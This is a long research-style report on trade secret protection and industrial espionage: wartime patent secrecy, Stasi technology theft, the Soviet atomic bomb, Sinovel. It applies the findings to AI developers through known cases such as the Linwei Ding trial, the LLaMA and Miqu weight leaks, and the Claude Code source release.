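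Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, followed 353,889 American inventors from 1976 to 2003, using the dates on which state courts accepted the doctrine. They measured each inventor's output by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. After a state accepted the doctrine, its inventors' output fell by 4 to 6% relative to inventors elsewhere. The decline appeared two to four years after the change and was no longer statistically significant after five. That may be because people adjusted, or because the data included fewer affected inventors after five years (11,777, against 23,527 after two). A cruder comparison of whole states showed a drop of about 25 percentage points, but it could not account for differences between individual inventors.

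Part of the decline may again be a switch from patents to secrecy. To test this, Contigiani and colleagues compared "discrete" technologies such as chemicals, where a product depends on few patents and a company has a strong reason to keep each one, with "complex" technologies such as electronics, where a company can easily swap some patents for secrecy. Patent quality, as measured by citations, fell only for discrete technologies. Companies had little reason to give up those patents, so a switch to secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

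The doctrine also did not make inventors' patents less novel in how they combined existing ideas, although one would expect it to if the main harm came from people and ideas moving around less. Inventors did shift towards patents with uses in a wider range of fields. Contigiani and colleagues concluded that inventors had less reason to impress employers in their own industry, because a court might stop them from taking those jobs. They acknowledged that their tests do not settle the matter.

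Courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, are among those that ruled against the inevitable disclosure doctrine. An AI lab there can sue a researcher who leaves with confidential files, but it cannot use the doctrine to keep that person from joining a competitor. If California courts accepted the doctrine, labs might lose fewer methods through hiring, but their researchers would have less bargaining power. It is hard to tell whether the researchers would also become less inventive, because AI systems are closer to the complex technologies, for which the study found no decline in patent quality.

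### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

In July 1940, Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order applicants to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. From 1941 an inventor who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted almost all of them on 30 November 1945.

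Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to measure what secrecy did to later inventions. Gross measured the gap between secret patents and ordinary ones of the same year and technical field, then compared the gap for early applications with the gap for late ones. Secrecy orders delayed patents by about two and a half years for people who applied in 1940 or 1941, but hardly at all for those who applied in 1945. A simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would mislead, because officials had chosen important inventions to keep secret. The secret ones went on to receive about 2.6 more citations each, against an average of 4.6.

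Among inventors who did not work on the government's wartime research contracts, long secrecy reduced later use. Secret patents from 1945, which stayed secret for less time than those from 1940, were nearly 15% more likely to be cited at least once and received about 1.65 times as many citations. The difference came mainly from inventions made three to four years later and then faded, so long secrecy delayed these inventors from using the work but did not permanently prevent it. Gross described a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions.

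Patent examiners, not inventors, chose most citations at that time, so the citations show which later inventions were closely related but not whether anyone had read the earlier patent. Gross also tested companies' citations of their own patents, since a secrecy order does not stop a company from learning from its own inventions. These did not show the same pattern, which makes it less likely that officials had simply picked better inventions as the war went on.

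Companies with a higher share of their wartime patent applications under secrecy orders were also less likely to patent in the same field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and for those without a government research contract. Patent records cannot show whether these companies stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents. Gross thought it more likely that they stopped inventing, because a switch to secrecy should have been more common among large companies.

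The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a given catalogue, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

The policy kept the inventions out of public view. Gross identified 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war and counted how often they occurred in the text of other patents and in books. Words from secret patents were no more common than the others until 1945, and then their use jumped. This test can only detect leaks that appeared in print, and an intelligence service that obtained the inventions would have had no reason to publish them.

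### Where the studies disagree

Png found that stronger protection raised research spending, while Contigiani and colleagues found that inventors produced less and Gross found that some companies left the field. The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A company that keeps more of its results secret can spend more on research while its inventors file fewer patents. The inevitable disclosure doctrine also differs from ordinary trade secret law because it restricts employees' freedom to join competitors.

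Trade secret laws let a company choose what to hide and keep selling the product, but a wartime order from the Patent Office could also stop it from selling the invention at all. That loss of revenue probably explains why companies abandoned the affected fields, and it should not apply to an AI developer that chooses to keep its methods secret. The loss of follow-on invention is more relevant, because people cannot build on an invention they cannot learn about, whoever decided to hide it.

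None of these studies shows whether secrecy increased or reduced innovation overall. If a law made every company in an industry spend 3% more on research but also hid each company's results from the rest, and the missing knowledge made each research dollar about 3% less productive, the two effects would roughly cancel out. The history of semiconductors suggests that the loss could be larger. Levin and colleagues thought that the industry's rapid progress in the 1950s and 1960s might have been impossible if companies had been able to protect their inventions strongly, since each advance built on the last.

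### What applies to AI

The surveys are a reasonable guide to how long AI methods stay secret when competitors learn only by talking, hiring and experimenting. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model secret for about ten months, which is within the range that the managers Mansfield surveyed gave for new products. This is only one case, and the managers were estimating when rivals understood a technology in detail, which is slightly different. But a year's lead matters more in AI than it did in most of the industries Mansfield studied. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as RAND estimates (see the first section), a rival that is a year behind in methods needs nearly three times as much computing power.

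The findings on copying apply to methods, not weights. Managers expected a competitor to need more than a year to match a major innovation, and to spend over half what the innovator had, because it would have to redo much of the development. A thief with a model's weights would skip nearly all of that work, so the delay that protected the surveyed companies would largely disappear.

The leakage rates in these studies are better read as a minimum for AI developers, which also face foreign intelligence services. Even a developer whose security stopped every spy could expect to lose secrets at these rates through ordinary business.

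Patents are a poor measure of AI research because much of the field has traditionally spread its ideas through papers and code. The nearest equivalent to the fall in patenting would be developers publishing fewer papers with less detail. The wartime evidence suggests that this slows outsiders, though probably less than the secrecy orders did, since outsiders can learn something by using the models that AI developers sell access to. It also suggests that limited sharing could reduce the damage. Gross found no loss of follow-on invention for companies with government research contracts, which could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. Those companies also had a guaranteed customer, so the sharing may not be the whole reason.

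Leaks do not make up for this loss, because they mostly reach other companies. The steel engineers helped people who could help them later, and kept their know-how from everyone else. An AI researcher at a competing lab can return the favor, but an academic or auditor who wants to check whether a model is safe usually cannot. The leading labs can therefore all know a method that the people who might examine it independently know nothing about.

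## What states have gained by stealing technology

The surveys in the last section did not ask managers about theft. States that steal technology usually hide both the theft and what they gain from it. East Germany is a rare exception. Its secret police, the Stasi, kept an electronic catalogue of the technical secrets that informants sent from the West, and the catalogue survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by chance.

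Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, compared this catalogue with the performance of East and West German industries to estimate what the spying was worth. They concluded that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A 2017 working paper of the same title describes their data and method at length.

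### What the Stasi collected

Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and East Germany relied on spies to get some of what it could not buy. The Stasi's catalogue lists 189,725 pieces of information received between 1968 and 1989, with complete records for 1970 to 1988. The average was about 8,600 a year, and the peak was 15,658 in 1988.

Nearly 3,000 informants supplied this material. Many were mid-level engineers at Western companies, and half of them delivered no more than four items in their careers. The most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344.

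State companies could send the Stasi lists of technology they wanted. In November 1986 the head of the optics and electronics maker Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip, then at the forefront of the industry. An informant codenamed "Joker" obtained the technology in September 1988.

Stasi evaluators recorded the date, the source and several keywords for each item. Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industries. They assigned "Microelectronics", for example, to computers and electronics. This let them classify 151,627 items. About two thirds concerned computers and electronics, and chemicals came a distant second. A short note counted as much as a full set of plans, because keywords show what an item was about but not how much it contained.

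### How the economists measured the effect

Glitz and Meyersson examined whether industries that received more stolen information became more productive. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If two factories have the same number of workers and equally valuable machines, but one produces twice as much, its total factor productivity is twice as high. Better technology is one possible reason, but better management or a steadier supply of parts would have the same effect.

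They calculated how it changed with a standard formula:

productivity growth = growth in output per worker − 0.33 × growth in capital per worker

If output per worker rose by 9% and capital per worker by 12%, for example, the extra capital would explain four percentage points of the growth and higher productivity the other five.

For each industry, they then compared the stolen items that arrived over three years, relative to the industry's output, with the change in the productivity gap over the next three years. They allowed for the initial gap and for the number of patents each side applied for, as a rough measure of its own research, as well as for lasting differences between industries and events that affected every industry in the same year.

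East German industries that received more information from spies caught up faster. In the working paper, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in the flow of information narrowed an industry's productivity gap with West Germany by 6.9 percentage points over three years. The published paper's figure was 7.3 points, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF, *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022). The effect was smaller over one year, as one would expect if factories needed time to apply what the spies sent.

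The Stasi chose its targets, which complicates the comparison. It would understate the benefit of spying if the Stasi sent more spies into industries that it expected to fall behind, and overstate the benefit if the Stasi favoured industries that were about to catch up anyway.

Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this in two ways. They first predicted the flow of information from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi could not have placed in response to later events. They then used the gaps left when informants stopped reporting, often perhaps because they had retired or changed jobs. The estimated effect was about a third larger than the original estimate with the first method and two and a half times as large with the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. They kept the original estimate, the lowest of the three, as their main result.

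They also repeated the calculation for 18 other developed countries, none of which received the Stasi's reports. They did not find that West Germany pulled ahead of these countries when the Stasi collected more, as it should have if the reports had merely tracked bursts of West German innovation. West German industries also did not become less productive when spies took more from them, probably because East and West German firms rarely competed for the same customers.

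The main weakness is the economic data. East Germany had a planned economy with artificial prices, so comparisons with West Germany depend on how one converts its output into Western money. Glitz and Meyersson relied on a reconstruction from confidential internal statistics, which officials had less reason to falsify than the published ones. Errors in comparing levels matter less because the method uses changes over time. But the study covers only 16 industries, so a few with unusual histories could affect the result.

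### How much East Germany gained

Without espionage, East German productivity would have been 13.3% lower, which means espionage raised it by about 15%. *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, puts the return on espionage at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

The size of the gain is less certain than its existence. The 2017 working paper estimated it at 6.3%, while Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, which summarises another early version, gives 9.5%. The measured link between information and productivity barely changed between the working paper and the published one, so the larger total must come mostly from the method used to simulate an East Germany without spies.

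Even by the largest estimate, stolen technology did not bring East Germany's productivity close to West Germany's. The table, which uses the working paper's figures, shows West German productivity as a multiple of East German productivity.

| Industries | 1972 | 1989 | 1989 without espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Computers and electronics | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

The published estimate implies that, without espionage, the multiple for all industries would be about 3.3. East Germany therefore gained something like nine years of progress at the pace of its average industry, but remained far behind West Germany. In computers and electronics, the main target of its spies, it fell further behind during the espionage, though it would have fallen behind faster without it.

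Spying was cheap for East Germany. The Stasi's science and technology section had around 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988. The last head of the foreign intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that the service's yearly operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. Every estimate of the gain is hundreds of times larger, but the budget excludes the cost of the factories and engineers needed to turn stolen documents into products.

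### Which secrets were worth stealing

From 1980 the Stasi graded many of its items from one (very valuable) to five, and only 2.8% of the graded items received a one. Glitz and Meyersson found that these had by far the largest effect on productivity, while the items graded "valuable" or average, which made up the great majority, had no measurable effect. The grades were imperfect, since low-graded items also seemed to have helped a little. But the pattern suggests that a company can prevent much of the damage from espionage by guarding a small part of what it knows, if it can tell which part that is.

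Stolen information helped most in industries where East Germany's productivity was already close to West Germany's. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of this gap. An extra item of information had about six times as large an effect in the group with the smallest gap as in the group with the second-largest. In the group with the largest gap, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. They suggest that engineers who were nearly as advanced as their West German counterparts better understood how to use what the spies brought.

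A country without good AI researchers would gain little from a stolen training method, but one whose labs are a few months behind could probably use it almost at once. So the rivals that developers most want to hold back are also the ones best able to benefit from theft.

Glitz and Meyersson found no sign that espionage was more valuable in industries that had trouble importing goods. Imports can help engineers understand a stolen design and build the equipment for it, so an industry that lacks them may need stolen designs more but be less able to use them.

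### What spying did to East German research

The spying seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information was associated with about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros of output over the next three years, when the average was 0.31. West German patenting did not change. A manager who could get a working design from the Stasi had less reason to pay for research that might fail.

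East Germany lost some of what it gained from spying because its companies did less research of their own. In the working paper's simulation, companies without spies would have done enough extra research to make up for about a quarter of the lost productivity. Patents are only a rough measure of research, however, and a company that builds on stolen designs may have less to patent even if it does as much work.

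Meyersson told the journal *Science* that espionage is "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader", in an interview excerpted by OODA Loop. In the same article, the historian Kristie Macrakis noted that East Germany had early successes, including copying IBM's leading mainframe of the 1960s. She argued that easy access to secrets discouraged investment in research over time, which hurt the country when it tried to make advanced memory chips.

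Dependence on espionage also left East German companies vulnerable when the supply of secrets stopped in 1990. Germany reunified that year, and the companies had to compete with Western firms that had decades of research experience. Glitz and Meyersson left open whether this dependence explains some of the East German economy's poor performance after that.

### Why stolen chip designs did not produce cheap chips

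*Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008) gives a much less favourable account of East German espionage. It follows Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electrical engineer and export salesman who became one of the country's most successful buyers of forbidden technology. Ronneberger once had a West German businessman buy an aircraft with an American laser-guided navigation system and fly it to East Germany. Soviet specialists removed the system, and the businessman resold the plane without it.

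In 1985 Ronneberger persuaded the Japanese company Toshiba to provide the equipment and know-how for making 256-kilobit memory chips, in return for 25 million West German marks. Toshiba had been the first company to produce them, while East Germany was still struggling with chips that held a quarter as much. Two years later Toshiba was caught up in a scandal over illegal exports to the Soviet Union, and it offered to return 95% of the money if the East Germans destroyed the evidence, including the chip designs. Ronneberger broke a set of templates and bathed them in acid in front of Toshiba's representatives, but these were copies he had made for the occasion, and East Germany kept the originals.

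East Germany had the designs, the equipment and the help of the leading manufacturer, but still could not make the chips at a reasonable cost. Each one cost more than 566 East German marks to produce, while similar chips sold in Western Europe for the equivalent of 18 to 54 marks at the official exchange rate. The government sold its chips to East German companies for 17 marks and covered the difference.

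East Germany struggled to build the extremely clean rooms that chip factories need, and shortages of materials regularly held up production. Engineers also had to master each generation of chips before moving on to the next. The country began mass-producing 16-bit microprocessors about seven and a half years after the United States. It managed a 32-bit processor only in 1989, using information stolen from Intel.

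Secrecy made things harder for the thieves too. Ronneberger paid 30% to 80% above the normal price for embargoed goods. His superiors distrusted him and searched his home. They also spent a year setting traps for one of his suppliers because he delivered hard-to-get items too smoothly. They found no evidence that the supplier was a Western agent, which made them more suspicious.

East Germany spent 14 billion West German marks on microelectronics, with little result. Zatlin concluded that industrial espionage did not help it narrow the gap in chips. Glitz and Meyersson also find that the gap in electronics widened, but they estimate that it would have widened more without the spies.

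The two accounts differ mainly in their measure of success. A spy service can make an industry more productive than it would otherwise have been and still leave it unable to compete. Zatlin also asks whether the country should have built a chip industry at all, a question the economists' method cannot answer. In 1985 Ronneberger negotiated to buy simpler chips from South Korea for about half what they cost to make at home. The South Koreans agreed to print an East German manufacturer's name on them. One of his colleagues admitted during the talks that the main purpose was to "save face before the Politburo".

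A rival that stole AI training methods could run into similar trouble, but one that stole finished weights would avoid most of it.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The most famous case of a state stealing technology is the Soviet Union's theft of the American atomic bomb design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with a British team in 1944, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before the United States had tested it. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb, essentially a copy of the American design, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test.

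The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the American project. By this estimate, espionage saved at most two or three years, and Holloway thought one or two more likely. Soviet physicists could design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter than the American one and about twice as powerful. They had copied the American bomb first because it was known to work and because failure could have been dangerous for everyone involved.

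Even with a stolen bomb design, the Soviet Union had to make its own plutonium. It had to find and mine uranium, purify it, make very pure graphite, build reactors, and chemically separate the plutonium from highly radioactive fuel. It built much of this industry with prison labour. Its first production reactor started in 1948, and the supply of plutonium largely determined the date of the first test. The Soviet army had also seized over 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany. Yulii Khariton, the chief weapon designer, later recalled hearing that this had saved about a year, which would make the uranium nearly as useful as the spying.

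Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet atomic bomb project, feared that the Americans were feeding his spies false information. Only a few scientists saw the intelligence, and they had others repeat calculations and measurements without telling them that an answer already existed. As a result, the theft saved less time than it could have.

The United States had tried hard to prevent such a leak. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted on compartmentalisation, the rule that people should know only what they needed for their own jobs. The physicist Leo Szilard, who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, later claimed that this rule had delayed the bomb by more than a year. His estimate is weak evidence, because he was a bitter critic of Groves and nobody can test how long the project would have taken without the rule.

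Richard Feynman, who supervised calculations at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1975 talk that the young technicians doing them solved three problems in nine months without being told the purpose of their work. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine problems in three months, invented better methods and worked at night without being asked.

Feynman also described a danger at the uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Workers who did not know how the bomb worked were unaware that storing too much enriched uranium in one place could start a chain reaction, or that water made this more likely. A visiting physicist noticed the problem, and the army had to let the plant's staff learn some of the secret before they could store the material safely.

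Los Alamos was more open. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let scientists discuss the whole design with one another, which helped them solve the problem of the plutonium bomb. It also meant that Fuchs, who worked on that problem, could describe it well. If Holloway and Szilard were both right, compartmentalisation delayed the Americans by about as much time as espionage saved the Soviet Union. Compartmentalisation did not stop Fuchs, the most damaging spy, but it may have stopped others or limited what they could pass on.

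An AI developer that divided its research into compartments would similarly lose fewer methods to any one spy, but its researchers would work more slowly, and some might miss a danger that a colleague on another team could have explained.

### A theft that left little to build

American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, supplied software and electronics that controlled wind turbines made by the Chinese company Sinovel. In 2011 an engineer at its Austrian subsidiary, Dejan Karabasevic, secretly copied the source code and passed it to Sinovel, which had offered him a well-paid job. American Superconductor found out when its staff inspected turbines in China that were running software it had never released.

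Sinovel already made the turbines, had used earlier versions of the software as a customer, and had help from an engineer who knew the code. It therefore had almost nothing left to build, unlike the Soviet Union or the East German chip industry. The theft probably saved it more money than time, because Sinovel stopped accepting and paying for deliveries under contracts worth more than $800 million.

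American prosecutors said that American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, over half of its workforce, because of the theft. A jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, and the company had to pay American Superconductor $57.5 million. The prosecutors did not charge the Chinese government.

Sinovel's theft is the closest case in this section to a theft of model weights, because the company took finished software, owned the machines to run it and could use it within months. Sinovel did not gain the ability to develop later versions as well as the original company could. The theft did not make Sinovel a lasting success either, and by 2012 it was making heavy losses as the Chinese wind market slowed.

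### What the victims lost

Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known attempts to steal business secrets from American companies. The cases came from court records, government announcements, news reports and security firms. China was the intended beneficiary in 129 of them. Of the 164 attempts, 126 succeeded, and more than half targeted one of the three largest listed companies in an industry.

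Some of the stolen information was commercial rather than technical. An operations manager at a Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, gave the company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit.

Kao and Tadepalli compared the victims with other companies in the same industry before and after the theft. Within five years, the victims' revenue and research spending were about 40% lower than they would otherwise have been. The companies did not recover for up to ten years. Revenue losses were concentrated where the victim had claimed large damages, and were greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli think losing a secret does less harm in a fast-moving industry, where it would soon have been out of date.

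The 38 thefts that failed provide a check. In one, a technical director at the paint company Valspar copied secrets to a thumb drive before leaving for a job with a Japanese competitor in Shanghai, but police arrested him before he could deliver them. Companies in this group did not lose revenue, which suggests that theft caused the losses at the companies where it succeeded. But companies that catch a spy in time may also be better run in other ways, which might be why their revenue held up.

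Ten years after the first successful theft in an industry, American exports of its products were about 60% lower than those of similar products, but Chinese exports had not gained. Worldwide exports of these products fell by 10%. If these estimates are right, the victims lost much more than China gained. That would fit East Germany's experience with chips, where having the designs was not enough to build a competitive industry.

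These trade figures should be treated with caution. Kao and Tadepalli themselves call the effects surprisingly large. Chinese exports also rose in industries where the theft had failed, so something other than espionage was affecting exports. Exports also measure only part of a state's gain, because it may want a technology for its armed forces or its own market. In Kao and Tadepalli's data, 88% of the targeted industries made products with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47% of all industries.

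The victims did not become noticeably more secretive. They filed at least as many patents per dollar of research as before, and were no less likely to share patents with inventors in China. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that companies may value exchanging ideas more than they fear further theft, or may think patents reveal little. One theft may therefore not lead an AI developer to strengthen its security much.

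### The thieves nobody caught

Kao and Tadepalli could study only detected and reported thefts. Their figures may exaggerate the damage from a typical theft, because a company is more likely to notice a loss that ruins it. But they probably understate the total damage, since many thefts stay hidden. The security company McAfee claimed in 2011 that every large company with valuable secrets had been broken into or soon would be, and that most would never know. McAfee sells protection against break-ins, so it had a reason to alarm its readers.

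Cases that reach a court over-represent careless thieves and companies able to investigate. They miss intelligence services that copy files without leaving a trace. Historians know about Klaus Fuchs's atomic spying for the Soviet Union because American codebreakers read old Soviet messages and he then confessed.

The Stasi's catalogue avoids much of this problem because it includes informants whom the West never found. But East Germany's gain is a poor guide to what another state could get, because the catalogue describes only one service, which may have been exceptionally good. The Stasi had the unusual advantage of spying on a neighbouring country with the same language and millions of family ties to its own. It also relied on people in place for years, whereas a modern service can steal a great deal through computer networks.

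Undetected theft also makes a victim overestimate its lead. In the summer of 1949, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one about two months after that estimate.

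## Known thefts and leaks from AI developers

By early December 2026, no AI developer or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading model. The known cases involve technical documents, internal discussions, source code, and the weights of two models that their developers had already shared with some outsiders. Much more is known about what left the companies than about what the recipients did with it.

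### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on systems that link thousands of chips to train one large model. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than two thousand pages of trade secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal account. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and special network cards. The case concerned the hardware and software for training models, not any model's weights.

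The Wire China reconstructed the story from the trial. Ding began uploading files the same month he had his first video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that soon offered to make him chief technology officer. He later left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, in which the Chinese incubator MiraclePlus took a 7% stake. In November 2023, while still employed by Google, he told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms of this size, and he proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's.

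Google nearly caught Ding a few weeks later, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December 2023, and closed the case after Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. By then he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. At the end of the month, somebody outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

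It is unclear whether anyone else received the documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them or opened them after the upload, but they said he sent MiraclePlus a video in which he presented Google's technology as his own. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it "very implausible" that anyone could use the documents to replicate Google's system or parts of it.

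Novak had been called to help Ding, but Chinese companies also had doubts. One investment firm turned down Ding's pitch for the Rongshu project because it left out too many technical details. According to a recruiter, another firm worried that Google engineers may not adapt well elsewhere because Google builds so much of its own infrastructure. Methods that work only on Google's chips are less useful to a company without them. But Ding was arrested before Zhisuan had time to build much, and a large Chinese company with experienced chip designers might have learned more from the same pages.

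A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters's *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft counts but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

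Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the decision on espionage, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

In October, the US State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry responded that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, as ABC News reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

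Ding had courted state-owned companies and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, so a Chinese state body might eventually have gained from his work. But so far the case is a theft by an ambitious employee, not a proven act of state espionage.

### The intrusion at OpenAI

A hacker stole design details from OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). OpenAI's executives told staff at a meeting that April and also told the board. The public learned of the theft only in July 2024, after two people familiar with the matter described it to the New York Times.

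OpenAI's executives kept the 2023 breach quiet and did not notify the police or the FBI because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, as Paganini (2024) wrote in *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach*. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, according to Verdict's *Hacker stole OpenAI’s internal AI details in 2023*. They may be right, but they seem to have reached this view without help from the agencies that know most about foreign hackers.

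Nobody has publicly traced a rival's product or paper to the stolen conversations. The hacker may have done nothing with them, or a competitor may have quietly used them. Researchers discussing their work reveal which ideas look promising and which have failed, and a rival who acted on such hints would leave little evidence.

### Two models whose weights escaped

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but within weeks programmers had the smallest version running on ordinary laptops.

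In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticising how the company had released LLaMA. Meta still published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July and let most companies use them commercially. It had already seen from the leak how many developers would build on its models if they could get them, though other considerations may have mattered more.

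A model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's best model at the time, which the company sold only through an online interface. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Hobbyists later combined it with other models.

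Meta and Mistral had both given copies of these files to outsiders, so no one had to break into either company to get them. The cases show how quickly weights spread after one recipient breaks the rules, but not how hard it is to steal weights that never leave the developer's own computers. The models were also weaker than the best models at the time, and a leak of the world's strongest model would help criminals and rival companies more.

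### Staff who leave for competitors

xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, in August 2025. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets and fraud. Li sold roughly $7 million of company shares and resigned three days later to join OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

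xAI says its former engineer Li copied confidential files on the day of his second share sale, and that it found out in a routine security review after he had left. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, xAI also said he had admitted the theft in a handwritten document at a meeting with his criminal lawyer present. Li has since denied wrongdoing, and the suit against him continues. A lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* says there is also a criminal case.

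xAI also sued OpenAI, which it accused of luring staff away to get at its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees" who had left for OpenAI at around the same time.

xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which Li understood well, and wanted to know how xAI had built its Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed the case for good in June. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she held that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential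 or knew that he might have done so. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired any xAI secrets.

The ruling leaves an AI developer with little protection against former staff sharing what they remember. Copying files leaves a record, but it is much harder to prove that a candidate revealed too much in a job interview. Ding made a similar distinction in 2022, when Rongshu's chairman asked him to explain Google's internal library to the start-up's engineers. He replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job.

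A larger dispute concerns consumer devices, not AI models. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, accusing one of the employees of downloading dozens of confidential hardware files (The Irish Times, *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft*, 2026). In August, Apple said that at least 11 more people had kept or used its information when they moved to OpenAI. OpenAI countersued in November, accusing Apple of stealing trade secrets itself and of trying to trap employees who wanted to leave. Apple denies this.

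OpenAI also said that 400 people had left Apple to work for it (Inquisitr, *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, 2026). Apple has so far accused about 13 of them. The others may have taken no files, but they still know how Apple works.

The number of trade secret lawsuits is a poor measure of how much knowledge moves between companies, because it also depends on how willing companies are to sue. Lawyers told Law360, for *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, that AI companies increasingly rely on such suits because other forms of intellectual property protect their technology poorly. The number of suits could therefore rise without any increase in leaks.

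### Code released by mistake

Anthropic has twice accidentally published the private source code of Claude Code, a programming assistant that customers install on their own computers. The version it launched in February 2025 came with extra data from which readers could reconstruct the source code. Anthropic removed the data, but made the same kind of mistake on 31 March 2026 and exposed about 512,000 lines.

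A security researcher noticed the second release within hours and announced it online. Thousands of copies soon appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the software and said the release had exposed no customer data. It asked GitHub to take the copies down, and GitHub briefly removed thousands of projects that Anthropic had not meant to target.

The code revealed features that Anthropic had not yet announced and how the company instructs its model to work through long programming tasks. Competitors could learn from this, but the release included neither Anthropic's training methods nor the weights of Claude, the model that provides much of the assistant's usefulness. The code also went out of date quickly because Anthropic updates the product constantly.

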